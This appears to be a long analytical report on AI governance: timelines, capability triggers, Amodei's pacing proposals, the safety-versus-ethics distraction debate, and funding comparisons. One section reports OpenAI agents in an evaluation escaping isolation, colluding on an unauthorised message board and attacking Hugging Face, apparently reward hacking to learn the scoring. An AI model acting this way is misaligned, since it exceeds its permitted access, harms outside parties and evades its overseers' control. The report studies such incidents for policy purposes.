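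The campaigners are right that moving the median forecast by six months should rarely change someone's career plans. Building the ability to pause is also useful on almost any timeline. But the date matters more for the pause itself. A pause that begins 20 years before any dangerous system could exist delays medicines and other benefits for much longer than one that begins shortly before. The campaigners reply that the danger is already close, which is itself a claim about timelines.

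### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly through the economy. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they recommend building resilience, which is society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. Their suggestions include reporting AI incidents, protecting whistleblowers, hiring more technical experts in government and helping defenders use AI. They oppose confining powerful AI to a few companies, partly because everyone would then depend on those companies not making mistakes.

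Resilience makes it less important to guess the date correctly. Suppose it halved the damage from an early arrival in the example, with or without special preparation. The worst loss would fall from 100 to 50, and the chance of early arrival at which special preparation breaks even would rise from 14% to 29%.

Resilience requires early warning, as a recent case in encryption shows. VandeHei and Allen report that unreleased Claude models found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards, which are meant to protect privacy for decades. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, so it is not an immediate threat, but cryptographers were alarmed enough to set up an emergency review group. If the standards had to change, organisations could begin replacing them before anyone could carry out the attack, which would not be possible if criminals had found a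 practical version first.

But resilience does little against a permanent disaster. A bank can restore its records after a cyberattack, but people could not recover from a permanent AI takeover. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will get that much power soon, so they have less reason than Kokotajlo to worry about this gap. Their opposition to restricting access also depends partly on when dangerous AI arrives. Making AI widely available helps defenders if its dangers grow slowly, but could be disastrous if a system capable of serious damage appeared next year.

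### Measures triggered by what AI can do

Governments and companies can also decide now what they will do once AI reaches a specified level of ability. This doesn't require anyone to predict the date and wastes few resources if AI comes late, but someone has to notice when AI reaches that level.

In the payoff example, a trigger that worked in time in 70% of early scenarios and went off too soon in 20% of late ones would have an expected loss of 13.2, compared with 16 for preparing now. A more sensitive trigger might work in 85% of early scenarios but go off too soon in 40% of late ones. Its expected loss would be slightly lower, at 13.0, despite twice as many false alarms, because a missed warning adds 60 to the loss and a false alarm adds only 10.

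Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress is a doubling of the pace of improvement, which the company can meet by either observing the doubling or expecting it. On 2 November, Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. Eight days later, it said it had met the threshold, relying on expectations rather than on its current models.

Allowing expectations to count makes a late warning less likely, but it also makes the decision harder to check. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. The company also redacted its forecasts from METR's assessment.

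The threshold is too precise for the available measurements. In August, Anthropic reported that leading indicators showed less than a twofold acceleration. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from the unredacted report. But METR's later estimate ranged from 1.3 to 3, so no one can reliably tell 1.97 from 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

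A trigger also needs to lead to useful action. According to Zinner, Anthropic plans to respond at this threshold by monitoring its staff and AI systems more closely, pursuing ambitious security research, testing alignment more thoroughly and producing reports that outsiders review. The company's policy also recommends more demanding steps for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to taking them alone.

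According to VandeHei and Allen, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want common limits on how far AI can exceed human intelligence, and want companies to prove that their safeguards work before going past each limit.

### Amodei's proposals

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a possible law on 30 November that combines general oversight with capability triggers:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
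- Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees.
- Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could extend the wait.
- The government could block the training or deployment of models that reached certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

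Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay is meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Amodei said no incident had prompted it. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on capabilities.

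*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's median estimates of how much these measures would slow AI down. The distributions behind them are very uncertain.

| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Delay one pretraining run by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
| Wait 14 days before using each new model for research | SAR arrives about 2 weeks later, top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) about 4 weeks later |
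| Wait 60 to 90 days | SAR arrives about 2 months later, TED-AI about 3.5 to 5 months later |

The six-week delay has so little effect in this model because research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks the estimate of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low. The waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply to every new AI model, but the estimates assume that companies follow them throughout the period of rapid progress. For the 60-to-90-day wait, the group also made the generous assumption that it would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement.

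These figures measure only delay. Amodei's stated purpose was to improve security and alignment, and six weeks of work on those could be valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrived no later. On StanislavKrym's post, one commenter wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another thought a whistleblower would expose a fake delay. Outsiders cannot yet tell whether the delay was real, which is a good reason to have independent evaluators inside the company.

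Lifland supports most of the proposals but thinks they don't go nearly far enough. Amodei rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so such a long slowdown probably requires an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an agreement. If China were determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as the US could without losing.

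This disagreement is partly about the payoff table. If a few months are enough to make AI safe, Amodei's waiting periods could prevent much of the damage if dangerous AI arrives early. If safety takes many years, they would prevent little, and only a much longer delay would be worth its drawbacks.

Others doubt that companies should design their own restraints. Amodei's September essay compared outside monitoring of AI companies to bank supervision. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replied that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties. The November proposals would partly answer this objection by letting the government block a model, but Congress has not passed them.

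Sacks made the opposite complaint, calling the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. VandeHei and Allen quote him as saying that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but businesses that make many small, customised models cannot. The charge would be strong against a law covering every model, but it is weaker against Amodei's outline, which targets frontier models and their makers. Even so, a badly chosen definition of "frontier" could catch smaller firms. VandeHei and Allen add that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. Exempting small models would reduce the burden on small firms but leave some of the risk.

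*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks prefers product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm their products cause, to government approval. Liability needs no forecast and costs little if AI turns out to be safe. It gives companies a reason to prevent harms that a court could trace to them, such as injuries from a faulty medical system. It is a much weaker deterrent against a catastrophe whose damage exceeds what the company could pay, and after an AI takeover there might be no court to order payment.

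## Whether concern about future catastrophe draws attention and money from present harms

Many critics think that talk of AI catastrophe has already shifted politics, research and charity away from present harms such as fraud, discrimination and job losses. Legislators who spend time on frontier AI have less time for these problems. This distraction argument became prominent in 2023, when the idea that AI might destroy humanity reached the White House and 10 Downing Street. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial from that year, which urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

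### How the two communities formed

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the AI safety community to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned that people might be unable to control a machine much more intelligent than themselves. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) turned this worry into problems engineers could work on. One was reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well. Another was scalable oversight, or how people can supervise AI whose work they cannot easily check. The effective altruism movement strongly influenced the field, much of which developed outside universities.

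*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) traces the AI ethics community to studies that documented discrimination by systems already in use in face analysis, health care and internet search. In one, researchers found that a health algorithm referred too few Black patients for care. The community draws on law and the social sciences as well as computing, and studies labour conditions, including those of the workers who label data for AI companies. Its two main conferences began in 2018.

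Researchers from the two communities can see different problems in the same failure. If a hiring system rejects qualified women, a safety researcher might ask why it learned the wrong goal, while an ethics researcher might ask why the employer could use it at all and who the women can appeal to.

Leading figures still disagree about which danger deserves priority. Silva argues that AI safety cannot succeed while it ignores racism against Black people. He cites Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who trace many of the safety movement's ideas to eugenics. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2023 that digital intelligence replacing humanity was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* warns that transformative AI may arrive within a few years and that the world is not ready. Some people on the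 safety side reject the idea that they must choose between these concerns. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* argues that concern about one danger from AI usually strengthens concern about the others.

Most AI ethics and AI safety researchers ignore the other field rather than attack it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to classify 3,555 papers by how far they engaged with the other field. About 95% did not engage with it in any depth, and only 32 rejected its approach outright. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's approach. They warn that this lack of engagement allows caricatures to persist, such as the belief that all safety researchers care mainly about the far future, or that ethics researchers deny what AI can do.

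Roytburg and Miller found that collaborations were similarly separated, with 83% staying within one camp. However, about half of the authors with at least two papers in their data had some work that touched both fields.

### Why "near-term" and "long-term" mislead

People often call the harms that the ethics community studies "near-term" and those that the safety community studies "long-term". Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) that dividing the debate this way was a mistake, because the two sets of concerns are connected. Prunkl and Whittlestone pointed out in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) that the labels mix several separate questions: when a harm will happen, how certain it is, how large it is and what kind of AI would cause it. The answer to one of these questions does not determine the answers to the others.

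| Harm | When | How certain | Scale | Kind of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A health algorithm refers too few Black patients | Already | Documented | Many patients | Narrow and already in use |
| Governments use AI to watch and intimidate critics | Already, and possibly for decades | Documented in part | Whole countries | Existing systems |
| AI replaces most workers | Within years, decades or never | Disputed | Most of the world | More capable than today's |
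| A terrorist uses AI to design a pandemic | Possibly soon | Uncertain | Up to billions of people | Today's or slightly better |
| AI takes over | From 2027 to never | Disputed | Civilization | Far more capable than today's |

Some forecasters think an AI catastrophe could happen in 2027, which could be before a court decides a discrimination case filed today, so "long-term" is an odd name for it. Present harms can also have long-term effects. A biased hiring system, for example, can reduce someone's earnings for the rest of their career.

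Silva's paper came out in November 2026, the month in which many forecasters brought their dates forward. Its main objection is that the safety community decides whose suffering counts as a catastrophe and whose counts only as bias. That objection does not depend on the forecast dates, although the labels also suggest that earlier forecasts should settle the dispute.

### What people disagree about

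Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to find out where arguments about AI risk diverge. They used language models to break down what guests said on the *Lex Fridman Podcast* into premises, then compared optimists with pessimists. For existential risk, the models compared 9,182 pairs of arguments and found contradictory conclusions in 7,526. They then looked for root disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled everything else.

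About 40% of the root disagreements over existential risk were about cause and effect, such as whether many well-behaved AI systems could contain a dangerous one. Another 26% were about forecasts, 19% about current facts and 11% about values. Disagreements about dates can make up only part of the 26%, because forecasts also include questions such as whether AI will improve gradually. Nearly half of the root disagreements over jobs were about forecasts. About a third of those over AI companionship were about values, such as whether a relationship with a machine can be a good one.

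These figures are weak evidence about the split between the two communities. The podcast's guests mostly make scientific and technical arguments, and the study sorts them by optimism rather than by field. Someone who fears job losses but dismisses AI takeover would count as a pessimist in one comparison and an optimist in the other. The study also has no category for standards of evidence, so it cannot show how much they matter.

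Silva's data are more useful on that point. Silva used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025 and recorded what evidence each safety or ethics paper used.

| Type of evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated measurements | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Systems in real use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

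Some of this difference is unavoidable, since a takeover that has not happened has no victims to study. But it helps explain why the two sides talk past each other. An ethics researcher may see a laboratory test as speculation about harm, while a safety researcher may think that evidence from real victims would come too late.

### The argument and its premises

In its simplest form, the distraction argument makes four claims:

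1. Talk of catastrophe gains attention.
2. Attention is scarce.
3. Present harms therefore get less attention.
4. This loss is worse than whatever people gain from the warnings.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct a more detailed version of the argument from newspapers and blogs. In this version, talk of existential risk attracts investment to AI, helps technology executives dominate policy debates, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that do not yet exist. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect is real, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would take attention from present harms.

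They find little support for most of it. Investment in generative AI did grow almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Executives also dominated policy debates about tobacco and energy, usually by playing down the risks. Companies have an interest in dealing with present faults that embarrass them. Google, for example, switched off an image generator that produced historically inaccurate pictures.

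Swoboda and colleagues accept that some distraction is possible but conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. His affiliation is a reason to check the paper's reasoning, though it does not make the reasoning wrong. The main weakness is that much of the evidence shows only that present harms still receive attention, not how much they would have received if nobody had warned of catastrophe.

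### Who listens to warnings of catastrophe

Warnings of catastrophe have reached people in power. In November 2023 the British government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where three of the four discussions about risk covered subjects related to existential danger. Safety papers also increased in Silva's data, from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of all accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%).

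The public seems less interested in future catastrophe. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not led to sustained public campaigning. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. If concern about catastrophe does draw attention or money from present harms, it is more likely to do so among ministers, funders and researchers than among voters.

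### Attention is scarce but can grow

People's total attention is limited, but the amount they give to AI can grow. Suppose a parliamentary committee spends 10 days a year on AI, all of them on present harms. In response to warnings of catastrophe, it increases this to 20 days, eight of them on catastrophe. The share spent on present harms falls from 100% to 60%, but the number of days rises from 10 to 12. If the committee added only two days and still spent eight on catastrophe, present harms would get four. The effect on present harms therefore depends on how much attention moves to AI from other subjects.

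AI research has followed the more favourable pattern. Ethics research has lost its lead over safety research, but it has not shrunk. Its share of safety and ethics papers fell from 90% in 2020 to 49% in 2025, but the number of ethics papers grew from 318 to 1,213, and their share of all conference papers stayed between about 5% and 7%. At the machine learning and language conferences alone, ethics made up 4.2% of papers in 2025, compared with 6.4% for safety.

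These numbers also do not show that present harms were competing with catastrophe for attention. Only 28 of Silva's 2,182 safety papers were mainly about biological risk, scheming AI, tests for dangerous capabilities or methods for controlling untrusted AI. Most were about how models work inside, how to attack them or how to train them to behave. Many researchers may have chosen these subjects because they feared catastrophe, but others may have found them interesting or useful to industry. The figure of 28 also leaves out research that appears only on company websites or as preprints.

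### What the survey experiments found

The best direct evidence on public opinion comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, *PNAS*, 2025). The paper reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

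Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while another group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how much impact they would have. The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance, which prevents choosing hypotheses afterwards to fit the results.

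The table gives the effect of reading about existential risks. The adjusted *P* value is roughly the chance of an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference, corrected for the many hypotheses tested.

| Rating | Study and scale | Effect | Adjusted *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
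| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
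| Likelihood of immediate harm | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

Reading about existential risk made people take it somewhat more seriously. Of the seven estimates for immediate harms, six were positive, but only one of those was statistically significant. The seventh was a fall of 0.42 points in the rated impact of immediate harms in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance at the 0.05 level and did not recur in the larger Study 3. Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

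The experiments therefore count against the idea that frightening headlines make people forget about bias or job losses. They are much weaker evidence about institutions. A participant can rate two dangers nine out of ten, but a legislator, funder or editor who chooses one subject often has to drop another. Reading five headlines also cannot reproduce the effect of years of lobbying or news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

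An informal analysis from late 2023, on which Swoboda and colleagues rely, looked at behaviour rather than survey responses. Google searches for AI ethics and for most of its leading advocates held steady or rose after existential risk became big news. In a simple statistical model, more interest in existential risk was associated with slightly less interest in copyright but more interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The model could not fully separate the effect of the warnings from that of general excitement about AI.

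### Where the money goes

Charitable money for preventing catastrophe has grown quickly. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to AI safety, security and training for the field, and it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists funders whose expected giving for 2026 totals about $1.8 billion, up from roughly $540 million in 2025. These are rough estimates, and some money appears twice because funders give to one another.

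The largest comparable programme on AI's effects on society is Humanity AI. According to MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*, ten foundations will spend $500 million over five years on areas such as work, democracy and education. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) reports that the programme's pooled fund awarded $8 million in May and set aside another $10 million for an open competition.

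Both sums are tiny compared with the cost of building AI. Five technology companies will spend up to $828 billion on infrastructure this year, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*.

| Spending | Amount in a year |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure, five technology companies, 2026 | Up to $828 billion |
| AI safety funders, expected in 2026 | About $1.8 billion |
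| Humanity AI, average over five years | $100 million |

On these figures, safety donors outspend Humanity AI by about 18 to one. The true gap is smaller, because consumer agencies, trade unions and civil rights groups also deal with fraud, unfair dismissal and discrimination involving AI but rarely record this work as AI spending. The $1.8 billion also includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, whose programme covers AI's effects on young people as well as biological and computer security. But the total leaves out what AI companies and governments spend on safety.

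The gap also doesn't show that one cause took money from the other, since their donors are mostly different. Coefficient Giving's main funders are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, while Humanity AI depends on older foundations such as Ford, MacArthur and Mellon. In November 2023, ten foundations had promised more than $200 million for present harms, so the later promise of $500 million suggests that this funding has grown. Coefficient Giving is also increasing its grants for global health and animal welfare this year.

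Manifund (2025) estimated that the world spends between 100 and 1,000 times as much on AI as on AI safety, and the 2026 figures give a ratio of about 460. If the five companies moved 1% of their infrastructure spending to reducing harm, they would provide $8.3 billion, more than four times the safety and Humanity AI money combined. Advocates in both communities therefore have much more to gain from the companies' infrastructure spending than from each other's budgets.

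Competition for people may be more serious. Coefficient Giving, itself short of staff, encourages the groups it funds to offer higher salaries. A researcher who knows how to test AI systems could work for either community. TechEquity, which campaigns to hold technology companies accountable, received $500,000 from Humanity AI, according to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a safety laboratory. Organisations with smaller grants will probably find it harder to recruit.

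### Where the two aims conflict

Few laws so far have clearly favoured preventing catastrophe at the expense of addressing present harms. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses as well as dangerous capabilities. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills against deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one about catastrophic risk from the largest models. One of his objections was that smaller, specialised systems could do as much damage or more.

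*Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) gives critics better support. Safety and security is one of the fastest-growing areas of AI policy in its survey of governments, but the rules mostly concern reliability, security and resistance to attack. Governments do much less about the surveillance, intimidation and discrimination that people experience. However, most of those rules are not about catastrophe either, so officials may be neglecting present harms in favor of engineering problems that they find easier to define.

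In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias. This shows that an agency can drop work on a present harm while continuing to work on more extreme ones. It is weaker evidence that concern about catastrophe caused the change, since the government also wanted the institute to concentrate on crime and national security.

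A deal in Congress could create a sharper conflict if campaigners accepted a federal override of state AI laws in return for mandatory testing of frontier models. People might then lose existing protection against deepfakes or unfair hiring to gain protection against an AI takeover.

Some conflicts are technical. Silva cites studies of hate-speech filters and alignment training that found harm to speakers of African American English. If a company tightens a filter to block more dangerous requests, it may also refuse more harmless requests from these speakers. It could correct the difference, but only if somebody thinks to measure refusals by dialect. In an example from Swoboda and colleagues, cleaning bias out of training data could help with present harms while doing little about existential risk, so a developer with limited staff might have to choose between that work and work on existential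 risk.

### Measures that serve both aims

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the two communities share many practical problems, including how to audit AI systems, explain their decisions and decide whose values they should follow. Several legal measures could also help with both kinds of harm.

| Measure | Use against present harms | Use against catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Compare errors and refusals across groups of people | Test for dangerous abilities and try to defeat safeguards |
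| Incident reporting | Find repeated fraud, injuries or unfair decisions | Find near misses, such as AI systems escaping a test environment |
| Liability | Compensate victims and discourage carelessness | Encourage precautions against harms that a court could trace |

Whether a measure addresses both present harms and future catastrophe depends on its details. An auditor who tests only whether a model can help build a weapon will learn nothing about how it treats job applicants. A law that requires reports only of events with many deaths would not cover thousands of small injuries.

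Shared measures can still save money. Audits for discrimination and audits for dangerous abilities both need legal access to the system, secure records and people who can run tests without the company's help. Once a government has paid for these, it can run both kinds of audit for less than it would spend on two separate agencies.

Few researchers now do this kind of joint work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found only 59 papers that engaged with the other field and combined its concerns with their own. Many applied a safety method, such as training a model on human preferences, to the ethical question of whose preferences it should learn. None dealt with making systems robust against attack, which was the subject of about a fifth of the papers that ignored the other field.

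### The break-in at Hugging Face

Both communities gained a reason to want such measures in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

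People worried about catastrophe can point to hundreds of AI agents that escaped their restrictions and worked together without permission. The agents did not need to hate anyone or seek power to do this. They were reward hacking, which safety researchers had worried about since at least 2016, on a much larger scale than in a laboratory demonstration. The incident does not show that the agents could have taken over anything more important or resisted a determined attempt to stop them.

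People worried about present harms can point to a real victim and a company that failed to control its product. They can ask who should pay without forecasting superintelligence. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*Los Angeles Times*, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026). The court has not yet ruled on the allegation.

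The case involved outside investigation, public disclosure and legal responsibility, which would also be useful after a more serious accident or a more ordinary one. Coefficient Giving notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research helped with the independent investigation. Safety funding therefore helped support an organisation whose expertise was useful in investigating a harm that had already happened.

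But the overlap is limited. The attack harmed a technology company through a security failure, a kind of problem safety researchers already study. A victory for California might make AI companies isolate their agents more carefully without helping a patient whom a biased algorithm overlooked. Someone like Silva could reasonably ask why this break-in received an independent investigation within weeks, when many people harmed by automated decisions never learn that an algorithm was involved.

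### Who sets the agenda

The critics' best reply to Hoes and Gilardi is that even if the public still cares about present harms, a small group may decide which dangers governments and companies act on. In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández and colleagues (2024) describe a "visibility gap" between the harms that researchers have documented and the more hypothetical ones that influential international initiatives discuss. They attribute the gap to private interests, geopolitics and unequal power.

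The safety frameworks in which companies set their capability triggers are the clearest example. Silva reports that these frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most contain no trigger for discrimination, however severe. Nvidia and Cohere are exceptions, and under Nvidia's framework, cases of large-scale unlawful discrimination go to an ethics committee. Since companies build tests for the dangers in their frameworks, the choice of dangers also affects which research looks useful and gets funding.

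Funding decisions are similarly concentrated. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the expected $1.8 billion in safety funding, and a typical grant from it now needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Faster approval helps if AI may soon become dangerous, but it also means that a few people can shape a whole field without consulting those whom AI already harms.

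Swoboda and colleagues would answer that technology executives had money and influence before anyone listened to warnings of extinction. Without those warnings, companies might have written frameworks about ordinary product faults, or none at all. The warnings can also work against companies by giving governments a reason to regulate them. This is a good answer to the claim that concern about existential risk gave executives their power, but a weaker one to the complaint that communities harmed by AI have little say, which remains valid whatever the cause.

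Researchers could test the agenda-setting claim more directly than they have by comparing the witnesses legislatures called, the staff agencies hired and the cases regulators opened before and after 2023. They could separate the effect of catastrophe warnings from that of ChatGPT by comparing countries where the warnings had more influence with those where they had less. If enforcement against present harms grew more slowly where the warnings were most influential, the distraction argument would be much stronger.

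If the critics are right about who sets the agenda, asking safety researchers to say less about catastrophe would not fix the problem, because companies and foundations would still make the decisions. A better remedy would give affected people a role in choosing what auditors test, what companies must report and what funders support. Humanity AI has put $3 million into one small attempt at this, AI Civics, led by the research institute Data & Society. It will begin with discussions in public libraries about how communities can influence the way companies and governments build and use AI.

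## Weighing a possible catastrophe against harms that are certain

Audits and liability can serve both aims, but budgets are limited. Someone with $1 billion may have to choose between helping people who are certain to suffer and trying to prevent a catastrophe that may never happen. This choice is simplest if we count only people alive today.

### What $1 billion has to achieve

According to GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, the best programmes that this charity evaluator has found save a life for between $3,500 and $5,500. They provide malaria medicine, mosquito nets, vitamin A supplements and cash incentives for childhood vaccinations. At about $5,000 a life, $1 billion saves 200,000 people. If an AI catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, then work on preventing it saves as many lives on average if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by

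200,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 1 in 40,000

or 0.0025 percentage points. Other reasonable assumptions give similar figures. If the catastrophe would kill 5 billion people, the break-even reduction is 1 in 25,000. If we count years of life instead of lives, and a child saved from malaria has 60 years ahead while the average person has 40, it is about 1 in 27,000. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) estimates that more than $1 billion of its past funding saved over 100,000 lives. At that rate, the break-even reduction would be only about 1 in 80,000.

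How hard it is to reach 1 in 40,000 depends partly on how large the danger is to begin with.

| Chance of catastrophe | Share of the danger that $1 billion must remove |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1/4,000 |
| 1% | 1/400 |
| 0.1% | 1/40 |
| 0.01% | 1/4 |
| Below 0.0025% | More than all of it |

The calculation shows that a person can prioritize preventing a catastrophe without caring about future generations or thinking a catastrophe is likely. It doesn't show that anyone should, because that also depends on whether money can reduce the risk. Spending money on a 0.1% risk that it can reduce is better than spending it on a 10% risk that it can't.

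The dispute is therefore about whether money can buy the reduction. Researchers have tested mosquito nets in many good studies, but nobody can run a trial on preventing a unique event. AI safety funders expect to give about $1.8 billion this year. To match GiveWell's charities, that money would have to cut the risk by about 1 in 22,000. It may do much better, achieve nothing, or even do harm if safety research helps companies sell AI and build it faster.

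Mosquito nets are also a high standard to compare against. A donor who cared only about lives saved per dollar might well choose them over any work on present AI harms. Nobody has a similar figure for the cost of preventing AI fraud or a biased hiring decision. The calculation is therefore little help in deciding how a regulator should divide its staff between discrimination and catastrophe.

### What governments should pay

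Governments will pay far more than $5,000 to save one of their own citizens. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses a figure of $10 million per life, which is typical of American safety policy. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual American GDP per head (about $85,000). Jones, a Stanford economist, points out that Americans in effect gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

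In Jones's main case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year until then. Across 10 million simulations with different inputs, optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of them it was zero, because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it.

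These percentages look too high even on Jones's own valuation of life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost each person about $134,000 and cut their risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The March 2025 version of the model seems to count the lost consumption for only one of the ten years. If all ten are counted and the other inputs stay the same, the best choice in the main case is to spend nothing. Spending becomes worthwhile only if the risk is above about 2.4%, and at 5% the best choice is about 8% of GDP a year. A large budget could still be justified, since the median researcher in the AI Impacts survey put the risk at 5% or 10%, depending on the question. But the case for one depends on either a risk of several per cent or spending that is more effective than Jones assumed.

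Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the usual method of American agencies to a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade, of which AI safety and governance would take up to $10 billion. They assume that the package would cut the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. The calculation then runs as follows:

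1. A catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million a life, the lowest value that the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, still well above the cost.

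About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans already alive, and that part alone exceeds $400 billion. The main weakness is the 0.1-point figure, which is a judgment. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 is a better estimate, but they do not derive either number from evidence about particular measures.

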